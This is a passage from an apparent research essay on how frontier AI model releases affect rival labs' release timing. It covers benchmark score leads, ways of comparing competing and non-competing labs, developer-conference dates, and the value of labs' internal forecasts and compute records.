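| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | Grok 4, 147.4 | 2.6 |
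| Grok 4, July 2025 | 147.4 | o3-pro, 148.8 | −1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 143.8 | o3-pro, 148.8 | −4.9 |

OpenAI declared its code red over Gemini 3 Pro, whose lead was less than half the size of o1's, perhaps because Google could put Gemini in front of far more consumers. If capability is what worries rivals, o1 should have caused more alarm than Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.1 hardly any. The scores are also imprecise enough that the intervals for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro overlap, so some of these leads may be partly luck. And a large lead gives rivals more to copy, so they may improve faster afterwards without trying any harder.

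A third comparison is between labs that compete directly with the new model and labs that do not. Suppose after the release of a coding model, labs that sell coding tools launch their next models 12 days ahead of schedule on average, and other labs launch theirs 8 days ahead. If the common causes affected both groups equally, the release accounts for the 4-day difference. Usage data could help sort the labs into the two groups, since it shows which models lose customers when a new one appears. But the difference would leave out any response that both groups shared, and with so few frontier labs, one late model could reverse the result.

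Studying launches tied to fixed dates would remove some of the doubt about timing. Google chooses the date of its annual developer conference months ahead, so a rival's actions the week before cannot explain why a model launched there came out that day. But rivals also know the date, and OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's conference opened. The conference also brings other news and happens only once a year. Andrews and Farboodi used major technology conferences as a comparison for their bond results, which is probably a better use of conferences than testing how labs respond.

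The labs' own records would be better evidence than any of these comparisons, as companies' own records were in the drug industry. They include training start dates, monthly computing budgets, and the labs' forecasts of their own future models. A forecast made before a rival's release is a direct estimate of what the lab would have achieved without that release. If a lab regularly beat its forecasts after strong releases by competitors, and only met them at other times, that would be good evidence of capability acceleration.

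METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can get much of this. Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff saw data on training compute, headcount and benchmark scores, as well as forecasts for a future model. Doing the same at four labs would take one person about 110 weeks, or a little over two years, which is a small effort by industry standards. Getting permission would be harder. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Monthly figures for that division are among the data a study of rivalry would need most.
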